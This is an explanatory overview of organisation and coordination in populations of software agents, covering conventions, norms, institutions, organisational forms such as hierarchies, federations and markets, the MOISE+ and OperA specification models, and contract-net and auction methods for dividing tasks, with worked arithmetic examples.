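# Organisation and coordination in societies of agents, and the collective behaviour of language-model populations

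## What is a society of agents, and why does it need coordination?

A society of agents is a lasting, open population of autonomous programs that interact in a shared environment under shared rules. The usual example is an electronic marketplace that persists as software buyers and sellers come and go. Researchers have studied such populations since about 1980, at first with programs they wrote by hand and more recently with programs that run on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The field borrows from economics, sociology and philosophy because human groups also have to decide who does what, who answers to whom and which rules apply.

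### Agents and systems of agents

There is no agreed definition of an agent. *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development* (Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge, 1998) gives a workable one: a computer system, situated in some environment, that can act flexibly and autonomously there to meet its design objectives. "Situated" means that the system takes input from its environment and can change it. MYCIN, an early program for medical diagnosis, was not situated, because it received its facts from a human user and gave its advice back to that user. "Autonomous" means that the system acts without direct intervention and controls its own internal state. A thermostat does both, but it is not flexible, so few people would call it an agent. A flexible system responds to changes in good time, takes the initiative in pursuing its goals, and interacts with other agents and people when that helps.

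In a language-model agent, a large language model makes the decisions. Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026) describe in *Multi-Agent Systems* the parts builders usually put around the model. A role definition, often just a written prompt, sets the agent's responsibilities. Perception turns text, images or other input into a form the model can use, and planning breaks an instruction into steps. Memory holds the context of the current task and sometimes experience from earlier ones. Execution carries out the steps, typically by calling other software. Older agents had only the knowledge their programmers gave them, so they could get stuck. A language model nearly always produces some decision, though Dignum and Dignum (2025) point out in *Agentifying Agentic AI* that it may be a very unexpected one.

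A multiagent system consists of several interacting agents, each with incomplete information or limited abilities, and nobody controls the whole. In a closed system, one designer chooses and writes every agent, and so can build the rules of interaction into them. In an open system, the agents come from elsewhere, with their own purposes and code that nobody else has seen. The designer of an open system can therefore specify only outward behaviour, such as which messages an agent may send or what it owes after accepting a contract.

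### What makes a population a society

*A survey of multi-agent organizational paradigms* (Horling and Lesser, 2005) treats the society as one form of organisation, alongside hierarchies, teams, markets and others. A society is long-lived and open, and it constrains how its members behave. The constraints might set a language for messages or a currency for payments, or forbid certain actions, and there may be penalties for breaking them. Members differ in their goals and abilities, and they are otherwise free to form tighter groups within the society or have nothing to do with one another. In some designs, a newcomer must negotiate a contract that states the conditions of entry. A society exists partly to make life simpler for its members, yet they must become more sophisticated to use its services, which Horling and Lesser call almost a paradox.

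In a society of agents in Horling and Lesser's sense, each member is a complete program with its own goals, and the members are not parts of a larger mind. The phrase recalls Marvin Minsky's "society of mind", but *Plain Talk About Neurodevelopmental Epistemology* (Minsky, 1977) describes a single mind as an organised society of very simple communicating agents.

Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, propose a much stricter definition, which requires individual objectives, shared rules and governance, autonomy, and a large population in sustained contact. A coding team with a planner, an executor and a reviewer does not qualify because none of the three has an objective apart from the team's. Agents that interact across the internet through ad hoc channels are excluded because they lack common rules. Chatbots are also excluded because, although they serve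 billions of people, they form no lasting relations with one another. Automated traders on a stock exchange have scale, rules and rival profit motives, but they execute strategies that their firms wrote, so Lee and colleagues consider the firms a society, but not the agents. They argue that no full society of AI agents exists yet by this definition.

The case of the traders is debatable, because the difference between following a fixed strategy and making one's own decisions is a matter of degree. Many of the hand-built agents for which researchers developed the theory would count as following fixed strategies. Horling and Lesser's definition concerns the population's openness and its rules and doesn't specify how richly the members reason, so it is the better definition for comparing old agents with new ones.

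### What there is to coordinate

Malone and Crowston (1994), in *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination*, define coordination as managing dependencies between activities. If two agents' actions never affect each other, they have nothing to coordinate. The definition is deliberately broad and covers competitors as well as partners, since competitors' actions also depend on each other.

The most familiar dependency is a shared resource. Suppose three workers in a workshop need the same machine. They could queue for it, use it in time slots fixed beforehand, let a manager settle each clash, or bid for it. Software agents can use all of these methods. The same methods can also divide labour, because an agent's time is a scarce resource and assigning tasks allocates it.

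A second dependency arises when one task needs another's output. The task that produces the output has to finish before the other can start, and the output has to reach the other task in a usable form. Dignum and Dignum give the example of two agents booking a trip, one the flight and the other the hotel. The flight agent finds no seat on the last day and extends the stay by a night. The hotel agent must then extend its booking, the preferred hotel may be full, and somebody should tell the traveller or ask permission. The plan changed while the agents were carrying it out, so getting the order right at the start would not have been enough.

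Agents may also need to make the same choice. Malone and Crowston briefly mention several people who share an office and want to buy a new rug. They have to agree on a colour, and no method of allocating scarce goods will settle that for them. Malone and Crowston also discuss actions that must, or must not, happen at the same time, and the splitting of a goal into subtasks, and they regard their list as unfinished. But the need to make the same choice deserves a closer look, because it is the one that agents cannot resolve by reasoning alone, however clever they are.

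### Two equally good answers

In the standard example, which Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham use in *Game Theory Course*, two drivers each pick a side of the road. Both do well if they pick the same side, and both do badly otherwise. The first number in each cell of the table is agent A's payoff and the second is agent B's.

| | B chooses Left | B chooses Right |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses Left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
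| **A chooses Right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player would gain by switching alone. Having both agents on the left is an equilibrium because if either moved to the right alone, its payoff would drop from 1 to 0. Having both on the right is another, equally good equilibrium. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* explains that players can usually reason their way to the equilibrium when a game has only one. When there are two, it is not obvious which one they should choose.

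Suppose A thinks that B will choose Left with probability *p*. Then A's expected payoff is *p* from Left and 1 − *p* from Right, so A should choose Left if *p* is more than one half. But what *p* should be depends on what B expects A to do, which depends on what B thinks A expects B to do, and so on without end. The payoffs cannot settle the value of *p*, because the table stays the same if one swaps "Left" and "Right" throughout. Any argument from the payoffs for choosing Left becomes an equally good argument for Right when the words are swapped. An agent with nothing else to go on can only set *p* = ½, and might as well toss a coin.

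Two coin-tossing agents match half the time, so each earns ½ on average instead of the 1 they could earn by always matching. Larger groups do much worse. The chance that *n* agents who toss independently all land on the same side is 2 × (½)<sup>*n*</sup>, which for ten agents is 1 in 512. Greater intelligence would not improve these odds, because the agents lack information about each other. Something outside the payoffs has to break the tie, such as an announcement, a memory of what happened last time, or a quirk the agents happen to share.

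Once the tie is broken, the solution tends to persist. If most agents already go left, *p* is above one half for everyone and going left is each agent's best reply. This is a convention, one of several equally good ways of acting, which persists because the others act that way too. The modern analysis comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1969 built on an idea of David Hume's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) retells Hume's example of two men in a rowing boat who settle into a common stroke without agreeing on one. Lewis's full definition also requires common knowledge and widespread conformity. According to *Convention for One Thought* (2026), later work has preserved the core of his analysis, that conventions are arbitrary solutions to coordination problems in groups.

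### Organisation, mechanism, norm and institution

Writers on agents use several related terms loosely. Horling and Lesser group "social laws, norms or conventions" together, and Picard, Hübner and colleagues note in *Reorganisation and Self-organisation in Multi-Agent Systems* that even "organisation" has no unanimously accepted meaning. It helps to distinguish four ideas.

Horling and Lesser define an organisation as the collection of roles, relationships and authority structures that govern how a system behaves. A role is a named position that different agents can fill, with its own duties and permissions. Roles both give and limit authority. In Dignum and Dignum's example, a boss may ask a secretary to bring coffee to a meeting, but not to the boss's home.

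A coordination mechanism is a procedure by which agents manage a dependency, such as the queue or the bidding in the workshop.

A norm is a rule of conduct that others expect an agent to follow and that the agent is able to break. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) emphasises the shared expectation. Dignum and Dignum emphasise the ability to break the rule, which also matters. Most people accept that a man may speed when driving his partner to hospital to give birth, and an engine limiter that made speeding impossible would miss much of the speed limit's purpose. Norms differ from pure conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on, which nobody gains by breaking when everyone else follows them. A norm may require an agent to give something up, so it often needs to be enforced with a penalty.

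An institution is an explicit set of roles, permitted actions, monitoring and sanctions that is external to the agents it governs. *Institutional AI* (2026) stresses that an institution does not depend on its agents' inner workings, and gives the example of AMELI, software that mediates between agents and applies sanctions for violations.

All four turn up in a warehouse where delivery robots from several firms carry parcels. The organisation consists of a dispatcher, the carriers who take the dispatcher's orders, and a maintenance role with authority to pull any robot off the floor. For the parcels the robots use an auction, much like one that Dignum and Dignum describe for delivery trucks: each robot works out what the job would cost it, given its position and the route it has already planned, and the cheapest gets the parcel. A norm tells empty robots to give way to loaded ones in narrow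 aisles. A robot with a dying battery may break it, and the others may well excuse that. The institution is the control system at the gate, which registers each robot in a role, records its movements and suspends any robot that keeps blocking the aisles. (That the robots all keep to the right is a convention; the left would do as well.)

The four can change separately. The warehouse could replace its auction with a queue without changing the lines of authority, or replace every robot and keep the roles. If the gate system went down, the norm about loaded robots might or might not survive for a while on reputation alone. The warehouse's designer could also fix some of these rules in advance as social laws, so that the robots don't have to bargain at every crossing.

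### Patterns that nobody planned

Some of what a population does is not written in any specification. Emergent behaviour is a pattern in a population that arises from interaction between its members and cannot be found by examining each member alone. In the driving game, for example, a hundred agents with no initial preference for either side might adjust to each other until they all drive on the left. Nothing in any one agent at the start would have indicated this outcome.

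Picard and colleagues contrast the organisation an observer sees in an ant colony, though no ant has a plan of it, with one that a designer writes down and imposes from above. Both can exist in the same system and disagree, as in a school whose staff follow a different structure from the one in its documents. A population that organises itself can adapt to unforeseen changes, but it is hard to guarantee where it will end up. A specified organisation allows such guarantees but copes badly with changes its designer did not foresee. Jennings and colleagues argue that saying overall behaviour "emerges" suggests that its relation to the parts cannot be understood, which leaves the builder with trial and error. Establishing whether a given pattern is emergent requires careful testing.

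### From distributed problem solving to Moltbook

Through the 1970s most researchers in artificial intelligence studied learning, vision or planning in isolation and expected the pieces to be easy to join into a whole agent. In 1980 a group of them met at MIT for the first workshop on distributed artificial intelligence. According to Jennings and colleagues, the group focused on how intelligent problem solvers could coordinate, rather than on how to spread a computation over many machines.

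In one early test problem, agents spread over an area listened for passing vehicles, and each made a tentative map of the traffic in its own part of the area. They exchanged maps to become more certain and to avoid tracking the same vehicle twice. In another, aircraft on conflicting courses chose one aircraft to plan for all of them. Randall Davis and Reid Smith's Contract Net, from the same period, let agents announce tasks and collect bids.

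These agents mostly worked towards common goals, but research on negotiation introduced conflicts of interest. Katia Sycara's PERSUADER simulated a labour dispute between a union and a company, with a mediator. By the late 1990s the internet had made open populations a practical concern, and over the following decade researchers built formal models of norms and roles, and software, such as AMELI, to enforce them. Other researchers turned to multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which agents learn their policies by trial and reward.

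Builders then began putting language models inside agents. Systems such as ChatDev and MetaGPT prompted copies of a model to act as product managers and programmers, forming closed teams with a common task. Others built larger populations, which Lee and colleagues trace from the small simulated community that Joon Sung Park and colleagues published in 2023 to a simulation with 10,000 agents in 2025. These builders used little of the older theory. Dignum and Dignum complain that builders of language-model agents hardly ever model norms, institutions or reputation explicitly, and they partly blame their own research community for not making its results known.

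Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post, comment and vote, is the closest thing so far to a large open society of agents. Lee and colleagues accept that it is large and complex, but they have doubts about its agents, because it is hard to tell from the public record how much of what an agent posts was its own decision and how much came from its owner's prompting.

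## What forms of organisation can a population of agents take?

If 1,000 worker agents may all talk to one another, there are 1,000 × 999 ÷ 2 = 499,500 possible links between them. Few agents could keep up with 999 others and still do their own work, so designers usually limit who deals with whom. Horling and Lesser sort the resulting organisations into nine forms: hierarchies, holarchies, coalitions, teams, congregations, societies, federations, markets and matrix organisations.

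### Hierarchies

A hierarchy is a tree in which reports travel up and orders travel down. In the strict version, an agent talks only to its superior and its subordinates. The tree usually matches the structure of the task. Someone splits a goal into subgoals and assigns an agent to each.

If each manager has ten subordinates, the 1,000 workers need 100 managers, who need 10 senior managers, who need one agent at the top, for a total of 1,111 agents. Every agent except the top one has exactly one superior, so there are 1,110 links, 450 times fewer than before.

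The drawback is that workers in different branches are far apart. A message to a colleague under the same manager takes two hops, but 900 of a worker's 999 colleagues sit in another senior manager's branch. A message to one of them climbs three levels to the top agent and comes down three. If every worker sends one message a minute to a colleague picked at random, an ordinary manager handles about 20 messages a minute and the top agent about 901. If the top agent fails, the organisation splits into ten groups that cannot reach each other.

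Giving each manager more subordinates shortens the routes through the tree but increases each manager's load. With 100 subordinates to a manager instead of ten, the longest route shrinks to four hops. With only two, each manager has little to supervise, but the longest route is twenty hops. Horling and Lesser describe a 2003 experiment by Yadgar and colleagues that found a similar trade-off in a hierarchy that tracked moving targets with thousands of sensors. Shorter trees gave more accurate results because the data was merged fewer times, while taller trees greatly reduced the load on any one agent.

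A manager can reduce the load by summarising what it passes up, but it may leave out an important detail. Letting lower agents decide more also helps. In some hierarchies, each decision goes to the lowest agent that has both the information and the authority to make it. A holarchy takes this further. Its units are "holons", Arthur Koestler's word for things that are wholes in themselves and also parts of something larger, as a department is within a company. A holon accepts a task from above and decides how to do it. It can therefore adapt without asking anyone, but this makes the performance of the whole system hard to predict for whoever assigned the task.

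### Federations

In a federation, the members of each group give up some of their autonomy to a delegate, often called a facilitator or broker, and deal with the outside world only through it. If the 1,000 workers are divided into ten groups of 100, each with its own facilitator, and the facilitators are all linked to one another, there are 1,000 links inside the groups and 45 between facilitators, 1,045 in all. No message needs more than three hops. With the same traffic as before, each facilitator handles about 190 messages a minute, roughly what a senior manager handles in the tree. There is no overloaded agent at the top, and the failure of one facilitator cuts off only its own 100 workers.

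An agent that joins a federation registers its capabilities with its facilitator and later sends its requests to that facilitator, which looks for another facilitator whose group can meet them. Because the agents never communicate directly, they don't need a common language, provided that the facilitators can translate. This makes federations useful for connecting old programs without rewriting them. Some facilitators also split a job into parts and distribute them. Others connect the two agents directly and take no further part, which reduces traffic but requires the agents to understand each other.

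The facilitators remain the weak point. They are bottlenecks, though smaller ones than the agent at the top of a hierarchy, and a group can barely interact with outside agents while its facilitator is down.

### Markets and societies

In a market, buyers and sellers decide for themselves what to offer, and an auctioneer, if there is one, only determines who wins. They communicate mostly through bids and prices. A factory that Michael Wellman and colleagues designed sells slots of machine time for jobs that each have a duration, a deadline and a value. An agent bids for enough slots to finish its job before the deadline and never offers more than the job is worth. Valuable jobs therefore tend to get the scarce slots without anyone ranking the jobs.

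A host usually sets up a market first, and traders then connect if they accept its rules. Markets are good at allocating scarce things but vulnerable to members who gain by cheating. In Kasbah, an early marketplace for software agents, buyers raised their offers gradually, and the first to reach the seller's price got the goods. Horling and Lesser point out that two buyers could agree to raise their offers more slowly and so pay less. Even honest buyers can find it hard to choose a bid when the best one depends on what their rivals believe.

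A society specifies less than any of these forms of organisation. Nobody assigns tasks, and any two members may deal with each other, so all 499,500 links remain possible. The rules simplify each encounter because an agent can assume certain things about a stranger.

Somebody has to define a society's roles, protocols and laws before agents can enter it. In one design, a newcomer can join only if it makes the society as a whole better off. Trusted agents often run common services, such as a directory of members or an arbitration office. Societies go wrong when the rules are so tight that members cannot reach their goals, or so loose that they no longer simplify anything. Rules may also favour one class of member over another. A newcomer that cannot use the compulsory services is shut out, however good it is at its job.

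### Groups inside a population

The other four forms mostly concern how agents band together within a larger population.

A coalition is a short-lived group with a purpose, such as buyers who combine their orders to get a bulk discount. Agents join because they gain more together than apart. Finding the best way to divide a population into coalitions is a hard computational problem. Horling and Lesser cite a result by Tuomas Sandholm and colleagues that, for *n* agents, checking 2<sup>*n*−1</sup> possible divisions is enough to guarantee finding one worth at least 1/*n* of the best. For 20 agents, that means checking 524,288 divisions to guarantee one-twentieth of the best value, and every extra agent doubles the work. Practical systems use simpler methods. In one electronic marketplace, buyers move between open purchase orders and join whichever is cheapest, with no guarantee of how well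 they will do.

Members of a team put the team's goal ahead of their own. More robust teams keep an explicit record of what their members have jointly committed to. In STEAM, Milind Tambe's design for simulated military exercises and robot football, an agent that finds the joint task finished, impossible or pointless must tell the others before it acts on that knowledge. Otherwise some agents might carry on with a plan that the rest had dropped. Keeping everyone informed takes time and requires extra messages.

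Congregations are long-lasting groups, similar to clubs, with no single goal. Agents join them to find suitable partners without searching the whole population. In 2002, Brooks and Durfee tested the effect of size by splitting a fixed population of buyers and sellers into more and more congregations. Smaller congregations took fewer resources to run but gave their members less choice, and medium-sized congregations produced the most value.

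In a matrix organisation, an agent answers to several managers. A warehouse is partly a matrix if a dispatcher gives the robots orders and a maintenance agent can pull any of them off the floor. Managers can share a scarce specialist this way, but the specialist has to deal with conflicting orders. Horling and Lesser describe a network in which one sensor might have to serve two managers tracking different vehicles and a third searching for new ones. The sensor gave tracking priority over searching and alternated between requests of equal priority. If that didn't resolve the conflict, the managers negotiated with each other.

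| Form | Who decides | How information flows | How it forms | Good for | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | Superiors | Reports up, orders down | Someone splits a goal into subgoals | Large tasks that divide cleanly | Bottlenecks, delays, loss of the top agent |
| Holarchy | Each unit, within its task | Up and down, some sideways | Designers group agents by function | Units that know their own work best | Unpredictable performance |
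| Coalition | Members, sometimes through a leader | Within the group | Agents join for one purpose, then part | Strength in numbers | Gains may not repay the cost of forming |
| Team | Members, for the team's goal | Among members, often heavily | Someone matches abilities to roles | Tasks too big for one agent | Cost of communication |
| Congregation | Each member | Among members | Agents gather by interest or ability | Finding partners cheaply | The best partner may be outside |
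| Society | Each member, under common rules | Between any two members | Designers set rules, then agents enter | Open populations of strangers | Complexity, barriers to entry |
| Federation | Delegates, in part | Through delegates | Agents register with a delegate | Mixed or changing populations | Overloaded delegates |
| Market | Buyers and sellers | Bids and prices | A host opens it and traders connect | Allocating scarce things | Collusion, difficult bidding |
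| Matrix | Several managers | Between the agent and each manager | Managers share agents | Sharing specialists | Conflicting orders |

### Why there is no best form

Horling and Lesser conclude that no single form suits every situation, and they say this is generally agreed. The arithmetic above is consistent with that conclusion. The tree keeps most managers lightly loaded but overworks the top agent, while the federation spreads the load over ten agents who must each be fairly capable. The better choice depends on how much the workers need to communicate across groups and how much traffic one agent can handle.

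The conclusion rests on a survey of many separate projects, most of which tried one or two forms in their own setting. The survey is good evidence that the forms have different weaknesses, but its comparison is qualitative, so a designer cannot use it to estimate how much worse a market would do than a team on a given job. Researchers have favoured hierarchies, teams, coalitions and markets, and Horling and Lesser attribute this partly to how easy these forms are to build.

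Many real designs combine forms. The sensor network just described also divided its sensors into regional federations, so that an agent following a vehicle could ask a few regional managers for suitable sensors instead of searching every sensor. However, an agent that holds a key position in two structures may be unable to perform either role well.

### Writing an organisation down

An open system needs a description of its organisation that a stranger can read and that assumes nothing about how the stranger works inside.

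Ferber, Gutknecht and Michel (2003), in *From Agents to Organizations*, object to the common design of the time, in which any agent could contact any other and had to verify the other's identity itself, which made impersonation easy. They propose describing an organisation only by the behaviour expected of its members, without mentioning beliefs or intentions, so that a member could be as simple as an ant or as clever as a person.

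The agent-group-role model describes an organisation using only agents, groups and roles. Every agent belongs to at least one group and plays at least one role there. Roles are local to a group, so a manager in one group has no special standing in another. Two agents may communicate only if they share a group. Dividing 1,000 workers into 100 separate groups of ten therefore cuts the number of permitted links from 499,500 to 4,500. Agents that belong to two groups can relay messages between them.

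Ferber and colleagues apply the model to a conference that reviews papers. Authors submit their papers in a submission group, the programme committee forms another group, and a committee member sets up an evaluation group with the reviewers. An author who has no other role shares no group with the reviewers, so they cannot lobby them.

Under this rule, an outsider isn't allowed to talk to a group's members, so it cannot ask them for admission. The solution is an entrance group, which anyone may join as a candidate. A gatekeeper that belongs to both groups checks the candidate against the requirements and authorises it to enter.

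This version of agent-group-role leaves out plans and duties. MOISE+, the model that Hübner, Sichman and Boissier (2002) present in *A Model for the Structural, Functional, and Deontic Specification of Organizations in Multiagent Systems*, includes both and has three parts:

- The structural part lists the roles and groups, how many agents may fill each role, and which roles one agent may combine. It also lists links between roles. Authority over another role always includes permission to communicate with it.
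- The functional part contains plans. Each plan breaks a goal into subgoals, which agents achieve in sequence, in parallel or by choosing one of them. It also bundles subgoals into missions, to which an agent can commit.
- The deontic part, which concerns duty, connects the other two. It fixes which roles may take on a mission and which roles must.

Hübner and colleagues argue that agents need both roles and plans. Agents that have only roles must work out a new joint plan each time they act together, and they have nowhere to store good plans. Plans alone leave agents without guidance when none of the plans fits. Their main example is a football team, which has both positions and rehearsed moves.

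A smaller example comes from Hübner, Sichman and Boissier (2010), in *Moise tutorial*, where several agents write a paper together. Here is the role of writer:

| Part | What it fixes for a writer |
|---|---|
| Structural | A writer is a kind of author. The group has one to five writers and exactly one editor. The editor has authority over the writers and may also be one. All authors may communicate. |
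| Functional | The "collaborator" mission is to write the sections, within seven days. The "bibliography" mission, which only one agent may hold, is to complete the references, within an hour. |
| Deontic | A writer has one day to commit to the collaborator mission, and one day to commit to the bibliography mission. |

The first duty is written obl(writer, collaborator, 1 day), which means that an agent in the writer role must take on the collaborator mission within one day. The plan requires the editor to finish drafting the title, abstract and section headings before the writers can start. If a writer fails in the duty to take on the bibliography, the editor acquires a duty to impose a sanction.

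The description doesn't cover how to write, so any program that can read it could take the role. One of the tutorial's writer agents only prints the name of each goal and reports it as achieved, and the software accepts the report. An organisation written in this way can track who has promised what and who claims to have finished, but the quality of the sections has to be checked separately.

A role in MOISE+ carries the same duties for every agent that fills it. OperA, a framework by Virginia Dignum and others, gives agents more room to negotiate. *An Organization-oriented Model for Agent Societies* (Dignum, Meyer and colleagues, 2002) divides the description of an agent society into three models. The organisational model contains the roles, the norms, the common language and the scenes in which roles meet. The social model records which agents have taken which roles, and on what terms.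 The interaction model records the agreements between agents.

One example is a trading society whose organisational model includes the roles of buyer, seller, registrar, who keeps track of the buyers and sellers, and market master, who introduces them. An agent that wants to sell must first make a social contract with the society, which covers its role, the period, the conditions and the penalties. If it then agrees to sell a bicycle for €500, the organisational model obliges the buyer to pay but sets no procedure, so the two agents draw up an interaction contract. This gives the seller two days to hand over the bicycle and the buyer one day after that to pay.

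OperA deliberately leaves the procedure open. Dignum, Dignum and Meyer (2004), in *An agent-mediated approach to the support of knowledge sharing in organizations*, want a description that neither depends on the members' internal design nor fixes all their interactions in advance. They contrast OperA with ISLANDER, in which supervising programs hold each agent to the exact protocol of its role. ISLANDER gives the owner more certainty, while OperA lets members find better ways of doing things. OperA's weakness in 2002 was in admitting new agents. Dignum and colleagues had no general way to describe what an unknown agent could do, so they could not match it to a role, and they left the problem to further research.

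### Changing the organisation while it runs

No form suits every situation, so a population may need to reorganise while running as its situation changes. Picard and colleagues distinguish cases by how much the designer settles beforehand. The change may be planned in advance, as when a football team agrees before the match to change formation after thirty minutes. More often the designer can only specify the warning signs and a procedure for responding to them. In the least planned case, agents adjust to their neighbours, and these adjustments change the organisation without anyone directing it.

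In organisational self-design, a system selects and adapts its own organisation. Horling and Lesser trace the idea to a 1983 paper by Daniel Corkill and Lesser. The agents have to notice that something is wrong, come up with alternatives, choose one and put it into effect. Picard and colleagues show that even identifying the problem is hard. Poor results may mean that the organisation is bad or that the goal was unachievable. If the organisation is to blame, the problem may be the roles or the agents who fill them, and new roles won't help if the problem is one incompetent manager. Coming up with alternatives is no easier, because a library of ready-made organisations may not contain the right one, and agents that invent their own face an enormous number of possibilities.

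Cloning is a much more modest repair, in which an overloaded agent copies itself and hands some of its tasks to the copy. In a 1998 design by Onn Shehory and colleagues, which Horling and Lesser describe, an agent measures its load by its processing, memory and communication. It considers cloning only when it cannot pass tasks to existing agents. It then calculates the best time to clone and looks for an idle computer to run the copy. When the load falls, the clones can merge or shut down.

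In the tree of 1,111 agents, the top agent is the obvious one to clone. A clone linked to the same ten senior managers could take half of its 901 messages a minute, and would keep the tree connected if the original failed. But cloning works only for software agents. A sensor that three managers need at once cannot copy itself, because there is only one sensor at that spot.

Any reorganisation uses bandwidth and computing time, and agents miss opportunities while the structure is changing. It also raises a question that Picard and colleagues ask but don't answer, which is what an agent should do about commitments it made in a role that no longer exists. If the warehouse abolished its dispatcher and let the robots bid for parcels instead, somebody would still have to deliver the parcels the dispatcher had promised for that afternoon.

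## How do agents divide work and fit their plans together?

A warehouse without a dispatcher needs another way to decide which robot carries which parcel and which goes first through a narrow aisle. Most procedures for such cases fall into four families. Agents can bid for tasks, exchange plans, make commitments to one another, or react to marks that others leave in a shared medium.

### The contract net

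Research on auctions among agents starts with Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*. An agent that has a task to hand out is the task's manager, and the agent that carries it out is the contractor. An agent can manage one task while it works on another. Smith's main example is a network that tracks vehicles, in which some agents have computing power but no sensors and need sensor agents to supply them with signals. The procedure has four steps:

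1. The manager announces the task. The message contains a short description, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid should include and a deadline. In the example, bidders must have a sensor and be in area A, and they must give their position and list their sensors.
2. Eligible agents rank the announcements they have received, and an idle agent bids on the one it ranks highest. Sensor agents prefer the nearest manager. They hold back their bids until just before its deadline, in case a nearer one turns up.
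3. The manager ranks the bids and awards the contract. It can do so as soon as a good enough bid arrives. In the sensor network, the manager picks several bidders that together cover its area, and tells each one which sensors to use.
4. The contractor does the work and sends a final report, with interim reports if the manager wants partial results. The manager can also terminate the contract, which ends any subcontracts under it.

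A contractor may split its task and announce the parts, which makes it the manager of those parts. When several agents do this in turn, they form a tree much like a hierarchy, although nobody designed it or saw the whole.

Managers and the agents that do the work choose each other, and they can use different criteria. In Smith's sensor example, sensor agents choose a nearby manager, while managers choose sensors spread over the area. A single priority number would work only if all agents agreed on what is important, so Smith lets them describe tasks and abilities in a common language.

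Much of the design is meant to reduce the number of messages. In a population of 100 agents with a broadcast channel, one task takes at most 102 messages: an announcement, 99 bids, an award and a final report. If the conditions rule out all but ten bidders, the maximum drops to 13. The manager doesn't notify losing bidders. When almost all agents are busy, task announcements only congest the channel, so idle agents can instead announce that they are available and wait for a manager to send them work.

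A manager that receives no bids can ask the other agents to reply at once, saying whether they are busy, ineligible or more interested in other tasks. It can then wait if they are busy, or relax its conditions if they are ineligible. The manager can also detect when a contractor breaks down and announce the task again. Smith tried the protocol in simulation and described several of its details as tentative. The protocol suits problems that break into large, fairly independent pieces, since small pieces may take more work to hand out than to do.

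### Why the cheapest bidder can be the wrong one

The original protocol leaves open how agents should calculate bids and choose among them. An obvious rule is to give each task to whoever can do it most cheaply. Suppose agents A and B can take one task each, at these costs:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent A** | 2 | 3 |
| **Agent B** | 3 | 10 |

The manager announces task 1 first. A bids 2, B bids 3, and A wins. A is now busy, so task 2 goes to B for 10, and the total is 12. If B had done task 1 and A had done task 2, the total would have been 3 + 3 = 6. Giving task 1 to A saved 1 on that task but added 7 on task 2, because A was no longer available. Horling and Lesser call the contract net "myopic" because a manager may tie up an agent that another manager badly needs, even when the first manager has a good alternative.

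Announcing task 2 first would have avoided the problem here, but a manager often cannot know the right order, and the tasks may belong to different managers. The loss also has no upper limit. If task 2 cost B 1,000, the total would be 1,002 instead of 6.

Repeatedly picking the best remaining pair of agent and task does better when measured by value than by cost. Gerkey and Matarić (2004), in *A formal analysis and taxonomy of task allocation in multi-robot systems*, report that this method achieves at least half the best possible total value. Suppose each task is worth 12, so that its value to the population is 12 minus the cost of doing it. Picking the best pair first gives a total value of 10 + 2 = 12, while the best assignment gives 9 + 9 = 18. Picking the best pair first therefore doubles the total cost, from 6 to 12, but loses only a third of the value.

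When each agent takes only one task, the mistake is easy to correct. The agents send all their costs to one place, and a standard algorithm, the Hungarian method, finds the best assignment. For *m* agents and *n* tasks, its running time grows in proportion to *mn*<sup>2</sup>. Gerkey and Matarić solved random problems with 300 robots and 300 tasks in under a second on a 700-megahertz processor. Communication is the larger burden, because 300 robots have to report 90,000 costs in total, though they can pack many into one message.

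Prices can produce the same assignment without a central calculation. At first, A and B both want task 1, so its seller raises a charge on it until only one still wants it. Once the charge passes 1, A does better with task 2. B would not switch until the charge passed 7, because task 2 would cost it 10 instead of 3. At any charge between 1 and 7, A therefore takes task 2 and B takes task 1. Neither agent needs to know the other's costs. Such auctions usually need far fewer messages than the central method, but they run more slowly, especially if prices rise in small steps.

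Agents can also correct a bad assignment afterwards. If A and B swap tasks after the first auction, B saves 7 and A loses 1, so both gain if B pays A between 1 and 7. The protocol has to allow swaps, because handing over a single task would leave one agent with two.

Reassignment is most useful when tasks arrive one at a time. If agents must keep their tasks, giving each new task to the best free agent guarantees only a third of the value of an assignment made with hindsight. Gerkey and Matarić report that no other method can guarantee more without a forecast of future tasks. If agents can give up tasks, the population can work out the whole assignment again each time a task arrives, although switching may waste work already done.

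### When tasks affect each other's cost

The computation becomes much harder when one agent can take several tasks and the effort each one requires depends on which others the agent has. In *The Power of Sequential Single-Item Auctions for Agent Coordination*, Koenig, Tovey and colleagues (2006) consider robots that share a set of targets to visit and must travel as little as possible in total. A robot already going to one target can visit a neighbouring one with very little extra travel.

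In a combinatorial auction, the robots bid on whole bundles of targets, and an auctioneer finds the best assignment by picking the bids that cover every target at the lowest total cost. But 20 targets form 2<sup>20</sup> − 1 = 1,048,575 bundles, and each further target roughly doubles the number. Finding the shortest route for even one bundle is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that is fast on every large case. Choosing the winning bids is generally just as hard.

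Holding a separate auction for each target, all at once, is simple but can make robots travel much farther than necessary. For example, ten robots might stand in a row, each 100 metres from the target opposite it, with neighbouring targets 1 metre apart. Each robot wins its nearest target, so together they travel 1,000 metres, although one robot could visit all ten targets in 109 metres.

Koenig and colleagues solve this by auctioning the targets in rounds. A robot bids the distance a target would add to its existing route, and the lowest bid in each round wins. Once one robot wins its first target, it can bid about 1 metre for the next, while the others must bid at least 100. It therefore wins all the targets, for a total distance of about 109 metres. With ten robots and 20 targets, the auction needs at most 200 bids, compared with more than ten million for a complete combinatorial auction.

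The total distance is never more than twice the shortest possible, though it can be one and a half times as long. This guarantee applies when the terrain is known, the travel distance between any two points is the same for every robot, and a robot can take any number of targets. It doesn't cover A and B, which could take only one task each. In *Sequential Bundle-Bid Single-Sale Auction Algorithms for Decentralized Control*, Koenig, Tovey and colleagues come closer to the combinatorial auction by assigning several tasks in each round. For a fixed number of tasks per round, each agent still submits only a constant number of bids.

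Sandholm (1993) tested contracting on a week of real delivery data from five Finnish dispatch centres belonging to two companies. Each centre first planned its own routes. It then offered deliveries to the other centres, paying at most what it would save by dropping them, and the others bid what it would cost to add them to their routes. The trades reduced transport costs considerably. The test also revealed three difficulties that would not have appeared in a simulation with independent tasks.

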